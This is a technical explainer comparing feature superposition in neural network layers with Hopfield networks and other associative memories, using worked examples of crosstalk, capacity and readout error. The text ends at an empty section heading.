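# Feature superposition and associative memory: where the comparison holds and where it fails

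## The two systems: a memory that restores patterns and a layer that packs features

An associative memory is a network that returns a stored item when it receives part of that item, a damaged copy of it, or a key paired with it. Human recall often works this way. *Memory in Plain Sight* (Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who smells a freshly baked pie and remembers family holidays, with the names and faces of everyone there. Physicists and neuroscientists have built mathematical models of such memories since the early 1970s.

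Feature superposition is a newer idea, from research into how trained neural networks work internally. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture, that a network represents by a direction and a strength in its activation space, whose coordinates are the outputs of a layer's units. A layer of m units has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than m features if their directions overlap. When it does this and the features can still be read, they are in superposition.

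Associative memory and feature superposition both represent many overlapping items with a limited number of units, so people are tempted to reason from one to the other. The term "associative memory" covers two different models. A Hopfield network stores whole patterns and repairs a damaged one through repeated updates. A linear associative memory stores key-value pairs and retrieves the value for a key with a single matrix multiplication. Most of the contrasts between memories and superposed features concern the Hopfield network, and the linear memory is much more similar to a feature code.

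### The Hopfield network

John Hopfield published his network in 1982. *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (Burns, 2024) traces the network's origins from a conceptual framework by David Marr in 1971 through mathematical versions by Nakano, Amari and Little. Hopfield drew on the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with many low-energy states. According to *Emergence* (2025), his original estimate of how many memories the network could hold came close to the value physicists later derived, and he received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

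The network has N units, and each unit takes the value +1 or −1. A pattern is one complete assignment of values to all N units. Every pair of units i and j shares a weight J_ij, the same in both directions. In the form that Yampolskaya and Mehta give in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025), the weights that store P patterns are

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_μi ξ_μj

where ξ_μi is the value of unit i in pattern μ and the sum runs over the P patterns. Each product is +1 if the two units agree in that pattern and −1 if they disagree, so the weight is a tally of agreements minus disagreements. This is the Hebbian rule. The name comes from Donald Hebb, whose 1949 principle Fusi (2021) quotes in *Memory capacity of neural network models*: when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger.

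To recall something, a user sets the units to a cue, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. The network then picks a unit at random and updates it:

s_i ← sign( Σ_j J_ij s_j ), with the sum over all units j other than i

Here s_i is the current value of unit i. The process repeats until no unit would change.

Six units and two patterns are enough to see it work. The cue in this table is pattern A with the first unit flipped.

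| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cue | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weight to unit 1 | none | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |

Units 1 and 3 agree in both patterns, so their weight is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. Units 1 and 2 agree in A and disagree in B, so the two contributions cancel and their weight is 0. Suppose the network now updates unit 1. The weighted sum is 0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 1, which is positive, so unit 1 becomes +1 and the network is back in pattern A. If the network had randomly picked another unit first, nothing would have changed, because each of the other five already has the same sign as its weighted sum. Once the network is in A, further updates leave it there.

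The outcome of flipping unit 2 depends on the order of updates. Patterns A and B differ only at units 2 and 5, so a copy of A with unit 2 flipped is also a copy of B with unit 5 flipped. The network returns to A if it updates unit 2 before unit 5, and goes to B if it updates unit 5 first. Ties like this occur because the example is so small. In a large network, two random patterns differ in about half of their units, so a lightly damaged copy of one is still far from the other.

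Why do the updates settle down at all, instead of wandering for ever? Hopfield's answer was an energy function:

E = −½ Σ_ij J_ij s_i s_j

The energy is low when units with a positive weight between them agree and units with a negative weight disagree. Changing unit k affects only the terms that contain s_k. Yampolskaya and Mehta show that the energy with s_k = +1, minus the energy with s_k = −1, is −2 Σ_j J_kj s_j. The update rule selects +1 when the sum is positive and −1 when it is negative, which is the value with the lower energy in each case. So an update can never raise the energy. In the example (leaving out the constant terms that link each unit to itself), the damaged cue has energy −1/3 and pattern A has energy −7/3. The drop of 2 is twice the weighted sum at unit 1, which matches the formula.

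There are only 2^N possible states, so a network whose energy keeps falling must eventually stop. The state where it stops is an attractor, meaning that repeated updates return the network to it from nearby states. The set of starting states that end in a given attractor is its basin of attraction. Fusi describes a hilly landscape in which the stored memories lie at the bottoms of the valleys, and Hoover and colleagues add a ball that rolls downhill from wherever the cue has placed it. The argument depends on the weights being the same in both directions and the units changing one at a time.

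Falling energy ensures that the network stops somewhere, but not necessarily at the right pattern. *High-Capacity Quantum Associative Memories* (2015) defines an associative memory as a mechanism that retrieves the stored pattern that differs from the cue in the fewest units, and a Hopfield network only approximates this. Reversing every sign in a pattern leaves each product s_i s_j unchanged, so the reversed pattern has the same energy as the original. Adding three stored patterns unit by unit and taking the sign of each total often produces another attractor that nobody stored. Yampolskaya and Mehta list such mixtures of an odd number of patterns as the most common kind of spurious attractor. *Memory formation in matter* (2018) explains that spurious states do little harm while the number of stored patterns is below a threshold, because they have smaller basins than the real memories. Above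 the threshold, crosstalk from the other patterns makes recall fail.

The update rule has a second form, which is useful for comparison with other systems. Define the overlap m_μ = (1/N) Σ_i ξ_μi s_i, which equals 1 when the current state matches pattern μ exactly and is near 0 when the two are unrelated. Apart from a small term for each unit's influence on itself, the update is then

s_i ← sign( Σ_μ ξ_μi m_μ )

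Each update compares the current state with every stored pattern and moves the unit towards the patterns that match best. In the worked example, the cue has an overlap of 2/3 with A and 0 with B. Modern Hopfield networks, also known as dense associative memories, make this comparison much more selective. In the exponential version, a softmax turns the overlaps into positive weights that add up to 1, with nearly all the weight on the best match. That change lets the network store far more patterns, and the patterns no longer have to consist of plus and minus ones.

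### The linear associative memory

The second machine solves a different problem. Hsu (2025), in *Associative memories*, a set of course slides, separates the task of restoring a corrupted pattern from the task of remembering associations, where the memory receives a key x and should return a paired value y. Burns uses the usual names for the two tasks, auto-association and hetero-association. The simplest solution to the pairing task is to add up one matrix per pair,

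M = Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

and to multiply the cue by M once. For the key x_k, this gives Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_k), a sum of all the stored values in which each one counts in proportion to the overlap between its own key and the cue. If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, every term except y_k vanishes and recall is exact. If the keys overlap, some of the other values leak in.

A better choice of matrix can avoid the leakage as long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. But a space of d dimensions has at most d such keys, so with more than d keys, no matrix can return freely chosen values for all of them.

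This memory has no attractors. Suppose it stores the values (1, 1) and (1, −1) under the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and receives the damaged key (0.9, 0.1). The output is 0.9 × (1, 1) + 0.1 × (1, −1) = (1.0, 0.8). The output has the same proportional error as the key, and nothing in the system pulls it back towards (1, 1). Applying a sign function to the output would restore (1, 1) here, because both entries are positive. Hsu analyses this memory followed by a sign function as a "one-step Hopfield network". The sign function can help only because the designer knows in advance that every correct entry is +1 or −1.

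If each value in a linear associative memory is the same as its key, the matrix M becomes the Hebbian weight matrix of a Hopfield network, up to a constant factor and the diagonal. The Hopfield network adds a threshold after the multiplication and a loop that feeds the result back in. Together, the threshold and the loop produce attractors and basins.

Researchers are still studying linear memories. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) cites recent work on sharp limits to how many patterns they can store. It also distinguishes classical distributed and recurrent memories from modern Hopfield memories and from attention-based variants that store every key and value explicitly. Results for one of these designs do not necessarily hold for the others.

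### The toy model of superposition

Many units in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes a network hard to explain unit by unit. One possible reason, called the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents more features than it has units, so the features cannot each have their own unit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network would ever do this. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so they made up data with known features.

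Each input is a list of n numbers x_1 to x_n, one for the strength of each feature. With probability S, the sparsity, a feature is absent and its number is 0. Otherwise the number falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The i-th column of W, written w_i, is the direction that stands for feature i, so h is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with w_i, adds a bias b_i, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², averaged over inputs, where I_i is the importance of feature i. The importance weights imitate tasks in which some features matter more than others. In a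 classifier of dog breeds, for example, an error about floppy ears would matter more than an error about the colour of the sky.

Without the ReLU, the network never uses superposition. It represents the m most important features in directions at right angles to each other and ignores the rest, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features of different importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model again kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Larger models behaved similarly. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, superposition began among the less important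 features and reached the most important ones only as the data became sparser.

A calculation with an idealised pentagon shows how two dimensions can represent five features, and the drawbacks of doing so. Each direction has length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a dot product of −0.81. Every bias is −0.31. A trained model would have somewhat different lengths and biases. The readouts for three inputs are as follows.

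| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the bias cancels the small positive overlap with its two neighbours, and the ReLU removes the negative overlap with the other two. The model recovers the right feature but underestimates its strength. If features 1 and 2 are present together, it happens to recover both exactly. With features 1 and 3, the readout shows neither of them and instead shows a weak feature 2, which was absent from the input.

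Packing five features into two dimensions reduces the total error only if inputs rarely contain several features at once. At 90% sparsity, about 59% of inputs contain none of the five features, 33% contain exactly one and only 8% contain two or more. The occasional failures therefore add less error than ignoring three features altogether would. At low sparsity, inputs with several features are common and packing adds more error than it removes, which is why the pentagon appears only when the data are sparse.

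The basic results are solid for this small model, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of them. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how much carries over to large networks. They expect superposition to generalise but are much less sure about the geometric arrangements, such as the pentagon.

### Where the comparison comes from

Elhage and colleagues, whose paper made superposition a subject of experiment, relate their work to two fields. One is compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long but mostly zero signal from a small number of measurements. The other is the study of distributed codes in neuroscience, in which many neurons together represent each stimulus. The comparison with associative memory does not come from their paper, and neither its related work section nor its list of 57 references names associative memory or Hopfield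 networks.

Burns, who works on the theory of memory networks, makes the link in an appendix that discusses the toy model. He observes that memories with related meanings tend to share neurons in the brain, and suggests that a Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) will show superposition if it efficiently learns the kinds of linked memory structure he studies. He offers this as a hypothesis, along with some analyses that might bear on it.

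In a looser version of the comparison, a reader commenting on a forum post about a variant of the toy model without a ReLU saw a deep connection to modern Hopfield networks. The reader cited their very large capacity and the fact that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. The point about random directions is sound, and Elhage and colleagues rely on it too. The point about capacity is weaker because modern Hopfield networks owe their capacity to the softmax, which gives the stored patterns weights with a fixed sum, so raising one weight lowers others. The ReLU in the toy model is applied to each feature separately.

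The comparison is appealing partly because the Transformers in which people study features also contain something like an associative memory. Attention compares a query with a set of keys, passes the results through a softmax and returns a weighted sum of values. Hsu shows that this is the same formula as one step of a modern Hopfield network before the final sign function. But attention retrieves information from other positions in the text, while superposition concerns how one activation vector represents many features at once, so finding both in the same network does not show that features are memories.

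There is also a practical reason to compare the two. Elhage and colleagues leave open the question of how many features a network should be expected to hold in superposition. They look to compressed sensing for upper limits and would like tighter ones. Memory theory has had precise answers to a similar-sounding question since the 1980s. The shared vocabulary of storage, recovery and interference adds to the comparison's appeal. Research on superposition has also moved towards memory in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) returns to the toy model to study how superposition relates to memorising training examples.

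None of this shows that a theorem about a Hopfield network applies to a layer of features. In the worked examples above, the Hopfield network restored a damaged pattern, whereas the pentagon received two features and output a third. The Hopfield network's weights also came from a formula, while the toy model's came from training. We still have to check which conclusions about memories also hold for features.

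## What the two share: overlapping items and crosstalk

The best argument for the comparison is that overlap produces the same kind of error in both systems. A unit in a Hopfield network receives the correct value plus many small contributions from the other patterns. A feature's readout in the toy model is that feature's strength plus small contributions from other features. Memory researchers call these contributions crosstalk, and Elhage and colleagues call them interference. In both systems, they come from dot products between nearly orthogonal vectors, and the same short statistical calculation gives their typical size.

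### The input to one Hopfield unit

Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, start the network in one of its stored patterns and ask whether it stays there. Call this pattern 1, so that s_j = ξ_1j for every unit j. With the Hebbian weights, the input to unit i is

Σ_j J_ij ξ_1j = (1/N) Σ_μ Σ_j ξ_μi ξ_μj ξ_1j

where j runs over all units except i. For pattern 1 itself, ξ_1j multiplies itself and gives 1 every time. These N − 1 terms add up to ξ_1i (N − 1)/N, which is very nearly ξ_1i, the value the unit should keep. Everything else is crosstalk:

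input to unit i ≈ ξ_1i + (1/N) Σ_μ≠1 Σ_j≠i ξ_μi ξ_μj ξ_1j

If a fair coin flip decides every value in every pattern, each product in the double sum is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are about P × N products. Yampolskaya and Mehta compare the sum to a random walk, in which most steps cancel and the typical distance from the start grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Each step here has size 1/N, so the crosstalk has variance PN × 1/N² = P/N and typical size √(P/N).

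The unit takes the wrong sign only if the crosstalk opposes the signal and exceeds it. The crosstalk is a sum of so many independent terms that it is close to Gaussian, so Krotov and colleagues calculate the probability of an error from the Gaussian tail. With N = 1000 and P = 100, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.32 against a signal of 1. An error occurs only if the crosstalk opposes the signal by more than 3.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.08%. On average, 0.8 of the 1000 units would flip at their first update.

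### The readout of one feature

If the toy model's feature directions have length 1, the dot product of the hidden vector h with w_i, before the bias and the ReLU, is

w_i · h = x_i + Σ_j≠i (w_i · w_j) x_j

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the readout in the same way and adds a third term for anything in a real activation vector that the listed features do not explain.

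Crosstalk grows with the number of active features, k, and shrinks with the number of dimensions, m. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. The dot product of two random unit vectors is the coordinate of one along the other, so it has mean 0 and variance 1/m. If each active feature has strength 1, the readout of an inactive feature is a sum of k such dot products and has variance k/m. The readout of an active feature is 1 plus the crosstalk from the other k − 1.

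Trained networks do not use random directions, but random directions are a fair benchmark. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs, for any n unit directions in m dimensions. Dividing by the n(n − 1) pairs gives a minimum average very close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Training can therefore affect which features overlap, for instance by giving larger overlaps to features that seldom occur together, but it cannot push the average squared overlap much below the random value of 1/m. The pentagon meets the bound exactly. It has ten ordered pairs with an overlap of 0.31 and ten with −0.81, and the squares of these overlaps add up to 7.5, which is 5 × 3/2.

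The derivations match almost line by line. Both have a signal of 1 and a sum of random overlaps whose variance equals a number of items divided by a number of units or dimensions. This part of the comparison holds, and it explains why the vocabulary of one field seems natural in the other.

### The same update, with one step missing

The resemblance is computational as well as statistical. Written in terms of overlaps, a Hopfield update first compares the state with the stored patterns, then adds the patterns together in proportion to their overlaps with the state. The comparison is a set of dot products, like Wᵀh in the toy model.

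Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, assign the two stages to separate groups of units. One group holds the current state v. The other has one "memory neuron" for each stored pattern ξ_μ. A memory neuron receives the dot product ξ_μ · v, applies a function f to it, and sends the result back to the first group through the same weights. If the memory neurons respond quickly and the state units pass on their values unchanged, the state obeys

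τ dv/dt = Σ_μ ξ_μ f(ξ_μ · v) − v

where τ is a time constant. A single step of length τ replaces v with Σ_μ ξ_μ f(ξ_μ · v). Now use the toy model's hidden vector h as the state and its feature directions w_i as the memory vectors, and let f add a bias b_i and apply a ReLU. The step becomes

h ← W ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The expression after the first W is the toy model's output x′, so reading out the features and then encoding the result again would be one update of this kind of memory. The match follows from the two sets of equations, and Krotov and Hopfield published theirs two years before the toy model existed. They call the units that hold the state "feature neurons", but these correspond to the toy model's hidden dimensions, while the toy model's features correspond to the memory neurons.

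Some published memory models come very close to this form. The circuits in *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) include memory neurons that compute exactly a ReLU of a dot product plus a bias. *Energy Transformer* (2023) describes a network block that compares its input with learned memory vectors and writes the result back through the same weights, transposed. The block is in effect an ordinary feed-forward layer with this weight constraint, run repeatedly.

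The toy model, however, stops at x′ and never writes the features back. Its training objective doesn't reward directions that would work well if the network wrote the features back and repeated the process.

In the pentagon, repeated write-backs can erase a feature or make it grow without limit. In the idealised version with a bias of −0.31, if the hidden vector is feature 1 at strength 1, the first write-back reduces the strength to 0.69, the second to 0.38 and the third to 0.07, and the fourth erases it. If the starting strength is 3, the neighbours of feature 1 also exceed the bias, and writing them back adds to feature 1. Its strength rises to 3.07, then 3.16, and keeps growing. Krotov and Hopfield's proof that the network settles requires an energy with a lower limit, which they say needs checking for each choice of functions, and the pentagon's energy has no such limit.

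The choice of f also affects which results carry over from associative memory to the toy model. *Energy Transformer* classifies a memory with a ReLU as a classical continuous Hopfield network because the ReLU grows slowly, and it reserves the modern kind for functions that peak sharply around the memories. *The Role of Recurrency in Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that a ReLU suppresses memories with a negative overlap but may let through too many with a positive one. So the toy model's equations fit a general framework for dense associative memories, but because the ReLU grows slowly, they lack the very large capacities that sharply peaked functions provide.

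### Stored items and active items

The comparison first fails on which items add noise. In an associative memory, every stored pattern contributes to the weights J, which are used in every update, so every stored pattern adds noise to every recall. In superposition, a feature adds noise to a readout only if it is active on that input, because an inactive feature has x_j = 0 and its term in the sum is zero however large its overlap with w_i.

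The difference comes from the write-back. When a Hopfield network is in pattern 1, its overlap with any other pattern is a random number with variance 1/N. This is the k/m law with k = 1, and it does not depend on P, the number of stored patterns. P matters only in the second stage, when each unit receives the sum of ξ_μi m_μ over all the patterns and the P − 1 small random overlaps add up. The toy model stops after the first stage, so it has no corresponding sum.

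The table below shows the consequences for a network of 1000 units and a layer of 1000 dimensions. A Hopfield error is a unit that flips at its first update when the network starts in a stored pattern. A feature error is an absent feature whose readout exceeds one half.

| System | Items stored | Items active | Crosstalk (signal = 1) | Errors per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | 100 patterns | 1 | 0.32 | 0.8 units |
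| Hopfield network | 200 patterns | 1 | 0.45 | 13 units |
| Feature layer | 100,000 features | 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 features |
| Feature layer | 3.5 million features | 10 | 0.10 | 1 feature |
| Feature layer | 3.5 million features | 20 | 0.14 | 700 features |

Doubling the number of patterns raises the noise in the Hopfield network, but multiplying the number of features by 35 leaves the noise in the feature layer at 0.10, because only ten features are active either way. More features produce more false readings only because more absent features could cross the threshold. With the threshold at five standard deviations, each absent feature has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million of crossing it. Doubling the number of active features increases false readings far more, because it raises the noise.

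The load P/N corresponds to k/m, and the total number of features has no counterpart in the formula for Hopfield noise. If we substituted that total for P, 3.5 million features in 1000 dimensions would give noise of about 59 against a signal of 1, wrongly implying that the layer could not work at all.

In the toy model, each extra feature adds a column of m weights, so 3.5 million features in 1000 dimensions need 3.5 billion weights. A Hopfield network of 1000 units, by contrast, has 499,500 distinct weights whether it stores ten patterns or a hundred, because each new pattern is added to the same sums. Krotov and Hopfield's memory is like the toy model, because each stored pattern needs a memory neuron with its own connections. The number of patterns therefore cannot exceed the number of memory neurons.

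In the linear associative memory, as in the Hopfield network, every stored pair contributes to every recall. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* calculates the interference for a version of this memory that first converts its keys into vectors of R random features. For dissimilar keys and random values, the interference is about the number of other pairs divided by R. With 100 pairs and R = 1000, that is about 0.1, the same as P/N in the Hopfield example, and the cosine between the retrieved value and the true one is about 0.95. If the keys resemble one another, their squared similarities add a second term that increasing R does not remove.

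The contrast between P/N and k/m is weaker in dense associative memories, which suppress the weaker overlaps. *Sequential Retrieval in Dense Associative Memory* (2026) explains that this reduces the interference between patterns. Krotov and colleagues quantify the effect for energies that are powers of the overlap. Replacing the square of each overlap, used in the classical network, with its cube reduces the noise variance relative to the signal from P/N to 3P/N². For 100 patterns in 1000 units, the standard deviation of the noise relative to the signal falls from 0.32 to 0.017. Each stored pattern still adds noise, but much less. A function with a hard threshold, such as a ReLU with a sufficiently negative bias, would remove the small overlaps completely before the write-back. The contrast is therefore sharpest for the original Hopfield network and the linear memory.

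Memory in vector symbolic architectures also follows exactly the k/m law. These models of reasoning represent each symbol by a random vector and a collection of symbols by the sum of their vectors. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) analyse how accurately a network can recover a sequence of symbols from such a sum. They find a signal-to-noise ratio of √(N/M) for M symbols in N neurons, which is √(m/k) in the notation for features. Their simulations agree with the formula for several types of code vector. When some positions in the sequence are empty, only the symbols present count towards M. The size of the alphabet affects only the number of wrong symbols the network could pick by chance. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) confirms that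 in large networks the ratio does not depend on the distribution used to generate the random codes.

Frady and colleagues describe their system as a model of working memory. It holds its contents in the current activity of the neurons and uses a fixed codebook of vectors for the symbols. A layer with superposed features has the same arrangement, with W as the codebook and h as the temporary contents. If features resemble a memory at all, they are much more like this one than like a Hopfield network, which stores its contents in the connections.

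### What the numbers assume

The Hopfield calculation assumes that the patterns are random and independent, that each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that the network starts in a stored pattern with no errors. It also covers only the first update, because once some units have flipped, the state is no longer independent of the other patterns in the way the random walk requires.

For features, the calculation assumes independent random directions, exactly k active features at strength 1, and no connection between which features are active and how their directions overlap. The toy model instead draws strengths uniformly between 0 and 1. The average squared strength is therefore 1/3, which lowers the crosstalk variance to k/(3m), but a threshold of one half would then miss about half of the active features.

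The Gaussian assumption may be inaccurate here, because the figure of 3.5 million depends on an event five standard deviations from the mean, where such approximations are often poor. For random unit directions in 1000 dimensions with ten features active, a more exact calculation changes the false-reading rate by only a few per cent, but the tails may differ for learned directions.

Independence matters more. Among 3.5 million random directions, some overlap with w_i much more than is typical. If the ten active features were the ten with the largest overlaps, their contributions would all have the same sign, and the readout for feature i would be about 1.5 even though the feature is absent. A random choice of ten would almost never produce that set, but real features do not occur at random. A page about dogs contains many related features at once, and if their directions are also similar,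 the crosstalk will be larger than the estimate from k/m.

The feature count is also very sensitive to the threshold, so the variance k/m is a much more reliable result than any feature count derived from it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the number of features at which the layer gives one false reading per input from 3.5 million to about a billion. But the layer then misses an active feature on roughly one input in 8,000, instead of one in about 1.5 million. Frady and colleagues describe the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. In their main task, though, every position holds exactly one symbol, so the network can pick the symbol with the highest score and needs no threshold. With the same 1000 dimensions and ten items, their approximation gives a wrong pick from 3.5 million symbols only about twice in 100,000 attempts. A feature layer usually cannot use this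 method because the number of active features varies from input to input.

### The correspondences

The systems also differ in what they return. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023), which analyses summed vectors and Hopfield networks with the same mathematical tools, distinguishes membership tests from reconstruction. Testing whether a sum of vectors contains an item requires already having that item, whereas a Hopfield network reconstructs a pattern without a list of candidates. Reading a feature is a membership test that also returns a strength, and the columns of W are the items to test.

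| | Hopfield network | Linear associative memory | Features in superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A pattern, with a value for every unit | A key and its paired value | A direction, with a strength that varies between inputs |
| Place of storage | The weights J, a sum over all patterns | The matrix M, a sum over all pairs | The direction in its own column of W, the current strength in h |
| Source of noise | Every other stored pattern | Every other stored pair | Every other active feature |
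| Noise variance for random items (signal = 1) | P/N | Number of pairs divided by key dimensions | k/m |
| Output | A whole pattern | The value for one key, mixed with a little of the others | A strength for each feature |

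## Reading an item back: settling into an attractor or a single pass

Crosstalk affects the two systems differently because of how they read items back. A Hopfield network updates its state repeatedly until it stops changing, while the toy model computes each feature's strength once. The nonlinear function is a sign function in the Hopfield network and a ReLU in the toy model. The Hopfield network's correct outputs are a finite list of patterns, while the toy model's are a continuous range of strengths. Computing a few small cases shows which of these differences matters.

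### Recalling a damaged pattern

Suppose a network of 1000 units stores 50 random patterns, and its cue is pattern 1 with 100 units flipped. The cue's overlap with pattern 1 is (900 − 100)/1000 = 0.8, so each unit's input is 0.8 times the correct value, plus crosstalk from the other 49 patterns. The typical size of the crosstalk is about √(50/1000) = 0.22, the same as without the flips, because reversing a random sign leaves it random.

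A unit takes the wrong value only if the crosstalk opposes the signal by more than 0.8, or 3.6 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 6,000. If all 1000 units update at once, the expected number of wrong units falls from 100 to about 0.2. In general,

overlap after one update = 1 − 2Q( m / √(P/N) )

where m is the cue's overlap with the pattern and Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. This is the noise-free case of a formula in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*.

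With the network in pattern 1, the signal is 1 instead of 0.8, and the chance that crosstalk outweighs it at a given unit falls to about 1 in 300,000. The expected number of errors across 1000 units is then below 0.004, so almost always every unit already has the same sign as its input and further updates leave the state unchanged. If the first update left one unit wrong, the second will probably correct it, because the signal at that unit has also risen to nearly 1.

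The energy function guarantees that the network settles if its units change one at a time. The guarantee is weaker if all the units update at once, as in the calculation above. The same work shows that the network may then alternate between two states forever.

Repeated updates matter more when the cue is worse. With 300 units flipped, the overlap is 0.4 and one update leaves about 37 units wrong, so the network needs further updates to correct them. In a simulation in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*, a network of 841 units with ten stored patterns recovered one of them from a copy with 40% of its units flipped.

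The formula holds only for the first update, because after that the crosstalk is no longer independent of the state. Perfoming later updates by putting each new overlap back into the formula implies that recall works up to about 0.64N patterns, but in simulations it fails at about 0.14N. The stability argument does not have this problem because its starting state is the pattern itself, which is independent of the other patterns.

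### Two features in one dimension, three in two

The smallest example of superposition has two features and one dimension. Shi and colleagues let each feature be present independently with probability p, always at strength 1. The two directions are +1 and −1, so the hidden value is h = x_1 − x_2. The readout is ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. It is exact unless both features are present, in which case they cancel, h is 0, and both readouts are 0.

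A standard score for such a readout is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The error here occurs with probability p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which approaches 1 as the features become rare. A linear readout never gets past one half. The best linear estimate of feature 1 is p + h/2, which is about one half when feature 1 is present alone and about minus one half when feature 2 is present alone. Making the features rarer does not help, since feature 2 still disturbs the estimate of feature 1 as often as feature 1 itself appears.

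| Probability of each feature | R² with ReLU | Best linear R² | Total error, both features packed | Total error, feature 2 ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The linear readout is better when p is above one third, so the advantage of the ReLU depends on sparse data.

The other example from Shi and colleagues has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart and no bias. Each pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2. When only one feature is active, the readout is exact at any strength, because the crosstalk on the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. The results are quite different when several features are active.

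| Strengths in the input | Hidden vector | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | w_1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | w_1 + w_2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2, 2, 1 | w_1 + w_2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the hidden vector unchanged. The vector is therefore the same when all three features are equally active as when none are, and no readout can distinguish the two cases. Elhage and colleagues note that, more generally, when too many features are active at once, several combinations can explain the same activation vector.

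A Hopfield network also sends many inputs to one output, but it is designed to do so. Thousands of damaged copies of pattern 1 should all end in pattern 1. In a feature layer, two inputs with different strengths should give two different outputs, so giving them the same output loses information.

### What a ReLU corrects

The ReLU in the toy model is an error-correcting step in one respect. Suppose a feature's readout is ReLU(x + c − 0.3), where x is the true strength, c is the crosstalk and −0.3 is the bias. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a step function that returns 1 if x + c is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

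| True strength | Crosstalk | ReLU with bias −0.3 | Step function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | +0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The ReLU deletes all negative crosstalk and any positive crosstalk up to 0.3 on an inactive feature, but none on an active feature. The readouts in the last three rows differ by exactly as much as the crosstalk does, and each is also 0.3 too low. A real feature at strength 0.2 disappears because the ReLU removes it just as it removes noise of that size. Shi and colleagues likewise say that suppressing small interference also shrinks the nonzero values.

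Deleting small disturbances on inactive features still greatly reduces the total error, because there are so many inactive features. Suppose a layer has 1000 dimensions and 100,000 features in random directions, with ten of them active at strength 1. The crosstalk on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of 0.10. With a ReLU and no bias, half of the inactive features have a positive readout, and their squared errors add up to about 500. Returning zero for every feature would give an error of only 10. A bias of −0.3 reduces the error on the inactive features to about 0.2. The ten active features then contribute about 1.0, with 0.9 from the shrinkage caused by the bias and 0.09 from crosstalk that the ReLU doesn't remove.

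Dividing every readout by 0.7 would remove the shrinkage for features at strength 1, but it would also amplify their crosstalk, and a feature at strength 2 would read as 2.4. No single rescaling works for every strength, because the ReLU subtracts a constant.

The step function corrects both kinds of feature, as the sign function does in a Hopfield network. This works only if every true strength is 0 or 1. If strengths carry information, the step function destroys it. The ReLU pulls readouts back to only one value, zero.

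### Mixtures of patterns and combinations of features

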